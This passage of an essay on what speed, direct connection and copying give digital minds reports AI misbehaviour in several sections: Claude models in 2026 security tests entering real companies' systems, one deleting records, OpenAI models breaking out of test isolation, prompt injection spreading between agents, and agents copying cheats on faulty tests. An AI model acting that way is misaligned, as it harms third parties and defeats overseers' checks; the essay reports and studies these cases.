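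Finally, every hour of work costs money. Sumner estimated that the Bun project cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If 64 agents had run for all 264 hours, that would be about $10 per agent per hour, and more if fewer were running. Much of the cost of long runs comes from rereading. An agent generally processes its whole context again at every step, so a long record of past work makes every later step more expensive, even with a discount for text that has not changed. The Bun agents read more than 100 tokens for each one they wrote.

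Speed costs extra as well. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, or twice that to run it 2.5 times as fast. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year, which would turn $10 an hour into about 60 cents in two years. An agent also costs almost nothing while it waits for something to happen, whereas a night guard earns full pay even when nothing does.

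### Sleep for machines

Sleep helps people store memories, and some researchers have tried to give AI systems a similar process. One reason is that a neural network that learns a second task often overwrites what it learned from the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tadros and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, interrupted training with periods in which the network received only random input and a simple rule strengthened connections between units that were active together. The network recovered much of its ability on the older tasks without seeing the old examples again. These were small networks, far simpler than today's language models.

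Other methods leave the weights unchanged and reorganise the agent's notes. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) gave a model a set of facts before asking any questions about them. While it waited, the model worked out likely consequences and rewrote the facts in a more useful form. It then needed about a fifth as much computing when answering to reach the same accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. The preparation uses computing too, so the method saves money overall only when several questions draw on the same facts. A model can keep working while another copy tidies the notes.

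An upload would have a harder time, because it would get tired as people do. Sotala describes two remedies that Carl Shulman proposed in 2010. One is to edit the upload's brain state to remove the effects of fatigue and boredom, which would require a detailed understanding of the brain. The other is to save the upload when it is rested and motivated, let it work until it tires, then delete it and start the saved version again, which would require only the ability to copy it.

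An upload restored from a saved copy would remember nothing that had happened since the save. The previous version would have to leave it notes, so the upload would still need the handovers that sleeplessness was supposed to remove. Today's AI agents face the same problem whenever they start again with an empty context window.

A fresh start can also be useful. In the Bun project, each reviewer saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. One piece of code compiled without errors and looked plausible, but a reviewer found that it would release the same block of memory twice, which can crash a program.

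## What does direct connection to other electronic systems add?

A person using a computer has to read its output on a screen and enter information by keyboard, mouse or voice. A digital mind can exchange data with another program directly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name high communication bandwidth as one reason an AI could surpass people even if it had only learned to imitate them. Today's agents have part of this advantage, since they can reach other programs directly, but they mostly do so by reading and writing text.

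### One action, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent whether the company has paid invoice 4471. The agent's model cannot open the accounts because it only reads and writes tokens. The software around it, called the host, handles everything else. The host has already put a list of tools into the model's context window, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. One of them looks up invoices by number.

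The model writes a request in a fixed format, giving the name of the tool and the number 4471. The host recognises the format and passes the request to a program connected to the accounts system. That program runs the search and returns the amount and the date of payment as text. The host adds this text to the context window, where the model reads it and either answers the employee or makes another request.

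A request like this might take 30 tokens, which DeepSeek's model would write in about 0.4 seconds, and the search usually takes less time than that. The employee would have to open the accounting program, find the search box, type the number and read the result, which might take half a minute. The difference hardly matters for one invoice, but at that rate 5,000 invoices would take the employee more than 40 hours.

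The agent doesn't need to make 5,000 requests either. It can write a short program that checks every invoice and returns only the unpaid ones. This helps because a model reads far more slowly than its network connection can deliver text. An ordinary gigabit link could deliver a million tokens of text, enough to fill a large context window, in about a thirtieth of a second. The model would take much longer to process it and would have no room left for anything else. The program can go through the data at the machine's full speed, and the model reads a summary. An employee who can program could do the same, so some of the advantage comes from knowing how to write the program.

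### A common standard

Each connection used to need its own software. If five AI applications each had to work with 40 tools, developers had to write and maintain up to 200 connections (5 × 40). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of shared rules for describing and calling tools. Each application and each tool needs to support the rules only once, which reduces the work to 45 pieces (5 + 40). @IT's Japanese article *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* ("MCP Is No Longer Anything Special") describes this change from multiplication to addition as the purpose of the standard.

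Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, in December 2025. *What Is an MCP Server?* (Mikelionis, 2026) explains how the parts fit together. An MCP server is a program that translates between the protocol and a tool or data store. The host runs a separate client, or connecting component, for each server. Servers do not receive the user's whole conversation or each other's messages, although the model may copy information from one server into a request to another.

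MCP spread quickly. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported that developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. By November 2026, monthly downloads were over 700 million, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026). Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automatic systems fetch the same kit again each time they rebuild a program. Requests are a better measure of use. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP requests more than doubled in August alone, to 98 times their January level.

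There is less evidence of how much time the connections save. @IT cites Pinterest's estimate that it saves about 7,000 hours a month from 66,000 uses of MCP tools, or a little over six minutes per use. That is plausible for a task such as finding a record in an unfamiliar system, but Pinterest was evaluating its own project.

Some companies have found the Model Context Protocol (MCP) a poor fit, though they did not criticise direct connection itself. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, said in March 2026 that it was dropping MCP internally in favour of ordinary programming interfaces, according to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*. The internet company Cloudflare argued in the same month that the usual way of using MCP does not suit agents on a large scale. One difficulty is that tool descriptions take up room in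 the context window, so an agent connected to thousands of tools could fill much of its window before starting work.

### The embodiment factor

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has proposed a way to measure how far a mind's ability to communicate lags behind its ability to think. In Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, the embodiment factor is computing power divided by communication bandwidth:

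embodiment factor = calculations per second / bits communicated per second

For a desktop computer of the time, Lawrence used figures of 10 billion calculations per second for computing and a billion bits per second for communication, a factor of 10 between them. For a person, Lawrence used a billion billion calculations per second, one estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain, and about 100 bits per second for communication, a factor of 10¹⁶. If every calculation produced one bit to report, the computer would need ten seconds to communicate a second's work, and the person would need more than 300 million years.

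These numbers are very rough. The estimates of the brain's computing power in Sotala's survey ranged over many powers of ten, and 100 bits per second is high compared with the 10 that Zheng and Meister found. But even if the numbers were off by a factor of a million, the gap between the person and the desktop computer would still be enormous.

Today's language models, when they communicate in writing, fall between Lawrence's desktop computer and a person. DeepSeek's model does nearly 8 trillion operations per second to write about 290 bits of text per second, so its embodiment factor is about 27 billion. That is far higher than the desktop computer's, but several hundred thousand times lower than a person's. The model's hardware could send data much faster, but the model has to put what it has worked out into words.

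| System | Calculations per second | Bits communicated per second | Embodiment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 2017 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 10 |
| DeepSeek's model, writing text | about 8 × 10¹² | about 290 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Person | 10¹⁸ | 100 | 10¹⁶ |

### Is a narrow channel an advantage?

Lawrence sees people's limited capacity to communicate as more than a handicap. People cannot send each other their whole state of mind, so they have to choose what to say and guess what others already know, which they do by building models of other people and of themselves. One of the paper's examples shows how much someone can understand from very little information. A woman whose mother is seriously ill is sitting silently on the sofa when her partner comes home and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she realises that he knows what has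 happened and bursts into tears.

Two computers would not need such a scene, because one could copy its data to the other. Lawrence compares the human mind to a racing car on bicycle wheels, which needs an extraordinary driver, and the computer to a go-kart with a small engine and sensible tyres. On this view, much of the depth of human thought comes from having to compress it, so a mind with fast connections would have less reason to develop such depth. Lawrence also speculates that consciousness may have arisen in this way.

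Human lives are short, brains are small, and people can share only a little of what they know. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths argues that these limits explain why people learn from few examples, break problems into parts, and build up knowledge over generations.

Both arguments explain features of human thought, but neither shows that a narrow channel is enough to produce them. Some experiments suggest that it isn't. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that when AI agents develop their own languages over a limited channel, those languages usually lack basic features of human language, such as building the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words.

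A fast connection also doesn't seem to prevent a machine from having abstractions. Chatbots can now explain why the famous six-word story that advertises unworn baby shoes is sad, though Lawrence said in the talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence* that a computer could not understand it. Chatbots learned from human writing, which already contains people's abstractions, and they have to compress what they learn because their weights cannot hold everything they read. Lawrence (2026) still used the comparison of embodiment factors in July 2026. The comparison explains well why people communicate as they do, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting connected machines to think shallowly.

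### What happened when machines traded with machines

Fast programs have been directly connected to financial markets for decades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour.

According to the account the two US market regulators published that September, an investment company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the value of large American companies. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster, although there were few real buyers.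 In 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in them, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and then began to rise. Trading in individual shares stayed disorderly for longer, with some selling for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

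Every program in this account did roughly what its owner had told it to do. Selling raised the trading volume, which triggered more selling. This happened too fast for anyone to see what was going wrong, and a person could have done little in 14 seconds. Later research by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency firms did not start the crash but made it worse.

Smaller events of this kind turned out to be common. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices from 2006 to early 2011, about 14 per trading day. In each, the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. Events shorter than about 0.65 seconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that a king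 is in checkmate, followed a different pattern. Johnson and colleagues concluded that below this length people no longer take part and the market consists only of machines reacting to machines.

Anton Golub and colleagues examined similar events and traced most of them to a different cause, a legal type of order that sweeps through the offers on one exchange without waiting for a better price elsewhere. A single large order of this type could cause a crash without programs reacting to one another. Most of the events also reversed quickly. The study shows that prices can move a long way before a person could react, but not how often machines were provoking one another.

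These programs were faster than a modern AI model because they were much simpler. At 13 milliseconds per token, a language model would barely have begun a sentence by the time a trading program had bought and sold many times. To compete in such a market, an AI agent would have to write a trading program and leave it to run. The speed would come from the connection, and the agent would be little better able than a person to step in.

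### What models did on computer networks in 2026

A program connected to a network does not have the right to use everything on it. Passwords and other controls are supposed to restrict its access, but in 2026 AI models became much better at getting past them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can take control of them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest network so far, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs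 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The models started without a password and had no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test left out several things that protect a real company. The developers' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching for intruders, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most organisations use. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

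Models have also entered real systems by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents during security tests. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In each case, a model looking for a hidden piece of information entered outside organisations' systems. One deleted records at a real company after mistaking it for the fictional target, which had a similar name. Another stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns of that stage.

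Anthropic found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, tried to hide what they had done, or worked with other agents. The company had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards, and their task was to break into something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. They show that a mistake in one setting can turn a test into an intrusion. Anthropic said the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first report of these events, mentions that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

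### Brain implants as the human answer

If narrow bandwidth puts people at a disadvantage, one response is to widen the channel. Elon Musk and others founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces, devices that record the activity of neurons and turn it into signals a computer can use. Its first aim is to help people with paralysis. Musk argues that, in the longer term, people need a much faster link to computers to keep up with AI and have some influence over it. Otherwise, he argues, a machine that can exchange trillions of bits per second would have to wait for people who communicate at a few bits per second.

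In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Musk estimated that people average less than one bit per second of output over a whole day. That seems about right. Matthias Mehl and colleagues found in 2007 that American and Mexican students spoke about 16,000 words a day. At five bits per word, that averages about 0.9 bits per second. But the figure is low mainly because people spend most of the day not talking, and a direct connection to the brain would not give them more to say.

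Implants have not yet made people faster than an ordinary computer user. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor by thinking about it. Neuralink measured his speed with a game of selecting squares on a grid. He reached 8 bits per second, while Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 bits per second using a mouse. On a grid of 1,000 squares, where each correct choice counts for about 10 bits, Arbaugh's score would be about 48 correct squares a minute.

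Other research groups decode attempted speech. Francis Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words per minute through an implant, with about one word in four wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues reached 78 words per minute with another patient the same year. Using the same arithmetic as for typing, these rates are about 5 and 6.5 bits per second. They are a large gain for someone who cannot speak or move, but less than half the rate of normal speech.

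Implants can carry data faster than a person could probably use it. The implant company Paradromics reported in 2025 that its device transmitted more than 200 bits per second in sheep. The researchers played sequences of tones and identified them from the animals' brain activity, so the test measured how well the device reads a signal that comes from outside the brain. To communicate at that rate, a person would have to make 200 bits' worth of decisions every second, and the evidence that conscious thought runs at about 10 bits per second suggests that nobody could. Receiving information faster would be equally difficult, because the person would still have to understand it.

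People could get around this limit by telling an AI system what they want done and leaving the details to it, but they can do that with a keyboard.

### What a connection cannot do

The most direct limit on an agent is what its owner allows. An MCP server has only the access its operator gives it, and Mikelionis advises giving it as little as possible and having a person approve any change to data. Waiting for approval makes the agent much slower, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Companies must therefore decide which actions an agent can take without approval, and they are likely to allow more as checking becomes a burden.

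Many older systems have no interface for other programs. A hospital may keep its appointments in software that only works through a screen, and a local archive may exist only on paper. An agent can operate a screen by looking at screenshots and sending clicks, but the screen was designed for people. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on this kind of work. A company can write a new interface for the old software, perhaps with an agent's help, but someone has to pay for it and make sure nothing breaks.

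Physical work is slower still. An agent connected to a warehouse's computers can order a pallet within a second, but a forklift has to fetch it. Genewein and colleagues note that AI's effects will depend greatly on its interfaces with the physical world and on legal and regulatory constraints, and they leave forecasts of robotics out of their analysis.

Connection also makes a digital mind easier to monitor. Every request passes through the host, so the host can record them all, whereas no employer could record all of an employee's thoughts and conversations. On 28 July 2026, monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving one of its test systems in an unexpected way, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. But a record helps only if someone looks at it, and even then a search can miss an incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company didn't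 discover it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

An operator can also cut a connection, as the exchange did for five seconds in 2010. Cutting off an agent is simple as long as people control the machines it runs on and the systems it uses. Whether they keep that control matters a great deal for fears of a takeover. Disconnecting agents can also be expensive, so a company that has handed them its orders and payments may hesitate to do it over a suspicion.

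Finally, a connected system can be fed false information. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house in London, with placing large orders that he planned to cancel, which gave other traders and their programs false information about demand. He pleaded guilty the following year. He had placed some of the orders on the day of the flash crash, though economists disagree about how much they contributed to it.

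Language models are vulnerable to a newer form of this trick. A model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page or email as text in the same context window, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document and hope the model follows them. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin showed that such instructions can also spread between connected agents. The agents in these tests trusted other agents inside the same organisation by default, so one that received a malicious instruction could pass it to another with more access. Google and JP Morgan Chase were among the organisations that acknowledged weaknesses of this kind.

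## What do copying and shared learning add?

Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and training a second one takes just as long. A company that has trained one model can copy its file to make a second with all the same abilities. DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre would take about two minutes.

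### Why nobody can copy a brain

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the layered programs that underlie today's models. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he traces the difference between models and brains to how people build computers. Manufacturers make digital chips so precisely that any two chips given the same instructions will do the same thing. This precision requires a lot of energy, but it means a model does not depend on any particular machine.

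Neurons vary from brain to brain, and as a person learns, the connections between their neurons adjust to suit those particular neurons. The same connection strengths would be of little use in another person's brain, and no instrument can read them all out. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. To make the map, researchers had to cut a dead fly's brain into thousands of slices.

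Hinton calls computing of this kind mortal, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Engineers could build mortal computers too, by using analog chips, which calculate with continuously varying electrical signals, and letting each chip learn to exploit its own quirks. Such machines might need far less power than digital ones, as the brain does, but they could pass on what they had learned only by teaching. A new machine would have to imitate an older one's answers until its own were similar, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. People have the same limitation, because writing can preserve their knowledge after they die, but every reader has to learn it again.

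### How copies learn from one another

Developers already use the kind of shared learning Hinton describes when they train a model. They run many copies at once and give each a different batch of data. Each copy calculates how to change every weight to reduce its errors on that batch. The copies then share these proposed changes, and every copy applies the average. Hinton calls the procedure "very democratic" in *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a podcast transcript from CEOInterviews.

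Suppose one weight is 0.50 in all three copies of a model. The copy that has read legal contracts would raise it by 0.03, the copy that has read chemistry papers would lower it by 0.01, and the copy that has read news reports would raise it by 0.04. The average change is (0.03 − 0.01 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.02, so all three set the weight to 0.52. They do the same for every other weight and end up identical. Each copy benefits from all three batches of text after reading only one. If the batches are the same size, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one copy had read all three before making a single adjustment.

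Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion weights send each other something like a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned, while a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits. A person who communicates at 10 bits per second would need about 3,000 years to convey a trillion bits. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton agreed with the interviewer that it is as if computers were telepathic.

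This comparison overstates how much information the copies exchange. A copy's proposed change depends only on the weights, which the others already have, and on the batch it has read, so it cannot give them more information than the batch contains. At one bit per character, 10,000 tokens of English hold about 40,000 bits, not a trillion. Yujun Lin and colleagues found in 2017 that they could compress the exchanges by a factor of 270 to 600 without making the trained networks less accurate.

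Averaging their changes lets the copies share what they have learned, whereas sending each other the text would leave each copy to learn from all of it. If 10,000 people each read a different book and then lent them to each other, a person reading one a week would need 192 years to finish them all. When 10,000 copies each read a different book and average their changes, every copy has learned from all 10,000. Hinton credits this method with giving chatbots thousands of times more knowledge than any one person.

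Beyond a certain number, adding another copy makes the average only slightly more accurate, because copies that read similar material propose similar changes. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that the largest useful batch, the number of examples averaged into each update, ranged from tens of thousands for recognising images to millions for playing the computer game Dota 2. The copies also have to stay similar. If they train apart for too long, the same weight may come to serve a different function in each one. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that copies could train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which cut the communication between them 500-fold.

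In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom wrote that a billion copies of a program could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour. The copies would need to store what they know in a common format, which Bostrom did not expect the first uploads to have.

### Do chatbots learn from their users?

Most chatbots do not learn from everyone who talks to them. A user's correction goes into the context window and affects the rest of that conversation, but the weights do not change, so another copy may be making the same mistake for someone else at that moment. Some chatbots keep notes about a user between conversations, but the software only adds these notes to the context window when that user returns.

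Developers can train a later model on collected conversations. Lessons from one user then reach every copy, but usually only after weeks or months. The company behind the code editor Cursor has made this cycle much shorter for one narrow task, suggesting a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 it described how it retrains the model using records of which suggestions people accepted. It could release a new version and collect the data for the next one in about two hours. This works partly because users immediately accept or reject every suggestion. When a chatbot gives someone advice about a job offer, its developers may never find out whether the advice was good.

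Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights as it works, is still mainly a research topic. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model to write its own study material about a passage and then update its weights by training on it. The share of questions about the passage that it answered correctly without seeing the text rose from about a third to nearly half. But as the model studied more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is one obstacle to continual learning.

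Developers also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. They test a model before release, and those tests would mean less if the model were different the next day. If a model kept learning from its users, one user's private information could turn up in another's answers, and people could deliberately teach it bad things. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from messages on Twitter, began posting racist remarks within a day, and Microsoft withdrew it.

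The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and reward, as saying that "we don't yet have" continual learning. Fixed weights were still the norm more than a year later, and all the frontier models that Vaid tested from several companies in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) had them.

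Hinton expects shared learning to matter more as agents do more in the real world. A faster chip lets a model read more books in a day, but it does not make a customer reply sooner or a seed grow faster. To gather more real-world experience each day, developers can instead run more copies and combine what they learn.

### How many copies could run?

Training a model takes so much computing that the same chips can afterwards run a great many copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ calculations and a copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, each copy needs about 3 × 10²¹ calculations a year, so the computing used for training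 could run about 300 million copies for a year.

Nobody had a human-level AI to measure in 2022, but a similar calculation is now possible for a real model. A model writes a token by making one pass through its weights. Training on a token takes that pass plus a second one in the opposite direction, which works out how to change the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the first. The computing needed to train on one token is therefore enough to write about three, whatever the size of the model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same amount of computing could write about 45 trillion.

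A copy that writes 78 tokens per second, as DeepSeek's model does, produces about 2.5 billion tokens a year. Llama 3's training compute could run about 18,000 such copies for a year, each writing 22 times as fast as a person speaks, or about 400,000 copies at speaking speed. Karnofsky's number is much larger mainly because 10³⁰ calculations is more than 20,000 times what training Llama 3 took.

The real number for Llama 3 would probably be lower, since chips are less efficient when generating one token at a time, and agents read far more than they write. But newer models often go through a lot of further training by trial and error, and the developer can use that computing power to run copies too.

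Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a different method in 2025. It compared the number of tokens that OpenAI's chips could produce with the number needed to do a person's work, and estimated that the company could run about 7 million "digital workers". The uncertainty ranged from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions. The estimate covered only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so these workers could not have replaced 7 million employees.

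Genewein and colleagues extended current trends by a decade. They multiplied the yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times) to get 11.25, which they rounded down to 10. After ten years at that rate, 10 billion copies of the same kind of model could run for every one running today, which is more than the world's population.

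The growth in spending could hardly last that long. Even if companies started from $100 billion a year, 2.5-fold yearly growth would take their spending to about $950 trillion after ten years, several times the output of the world economy. But even if spending stayed flat, the same budget could run about a million times as many copies after ten years if the cost of a fixed workload kept falling fourfold each year. Genewein and colleagues caution that the most useful future models may need much more computing power per copy, and that companies may use a large share of the new chips for research rather than for running copies.

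### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it assigned some groups to prove that smooth flows never break down and others to prove that they can. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes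 and gave them the Euler result.

The groups tried different approaches, and OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect their most useful ideas and pass them on. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each. A person speaking for 40 hours a week would need about 5,000 years to say all 130 billion. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, only one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so most of their work never reached the others. What did reach them came as text, not as changes to the weights.

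Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the company said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calculated that $15 million is the public price of 300 billion tokens from GPT-6 Astra. The agents wrote 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, so the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

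Copying let OpenAI move thousands of agents to a new problem without retraining them, a flexibility that no mathematics institute has. OpenAI also kept training the model during the project and switched the agents to a better version when one became available. It does not say that this version had learned from the agents' work. Nobody ran the same model on Navier–Stokes with only 100 agents, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the number of copies and how much from the strength of the model.

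Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on such problems with Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, Buckmaster said that OpenAI turned to the problem only after hearing about their work, and twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

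OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its project but denies seeing any of the pair's work before they published it. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. The agents also drew on years of human mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown that a carefully shaped force could make a fluid break down.

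### Do copies cooperate perfectly?

Bostrom expected that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems that human groups face. One of the most important, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that people in a large group often leave the work to others because they benefit whether or not they contribute.

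Suppose repairing a road is worth $1,000 to the households on a street, split equally among them, and costs whoever does it $100. On a street of five households, each gains $200, so any one of them would profit from doing the repair alone. On a street of 50, each gains only $20, so whoever does the repair loses $80, even though the street as a whole gains a net $900. In general, if a job brings a total benefit B to n people and costs c to do, a self-interested member will do it alone only when B/n is greater than c. Olson argued that large groups therefore need compulsion or private rewards, such as compulsory union dues or services for members only.

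If every member of a copy clan cares about the total benefit, B only has to be greater than c, whatever the size of the group. But running the same program does not give copies a common goal. Two copies of a selfish upload might each want the money for themselves. Today's agents get their goals from their training and instructions, and agents with the same weights can behave differently when their context windows differ.

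Even agents that share a goal have to divide up the work. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, but 10,000 can form about 50 million, too many for every agent to keep in touch with every other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse, because messages used up tokens that a single agent could spend on reasoning. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit for speed, since adding processors does not speed up steps that must be done in order.

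Holding the budget fixed understates how useful teams are to a company that can afford extra tokens, as OpenAI could. Mathematics also suits large groups because a computer can check a finished proof. Ten thousand agents can try different ideas, and it does not matter if nearly all the ideas fail.

### When copies make the same mistake

Work without such a check often relies on second opinions, which are less useful when they come from copies. Suppose each agent gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time. If three agents make their errors independently, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time, and with eleven agents it is wrong about 1% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, however many agents vote.

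Even different models make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Copies of a single model should be even more alike, though chance and different instructions create some variety. This similarity also helps attackers, since a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

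Copies can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

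Rejecting the cheats did not solve the problem. An AI reviewer checking the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The record may have shown them how to cheat as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. The habit could carry over to a new problem in the same conversation. There, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so restarting an agent removes some bad habits along with its memories.

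Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, again running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, the share of cheaters had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

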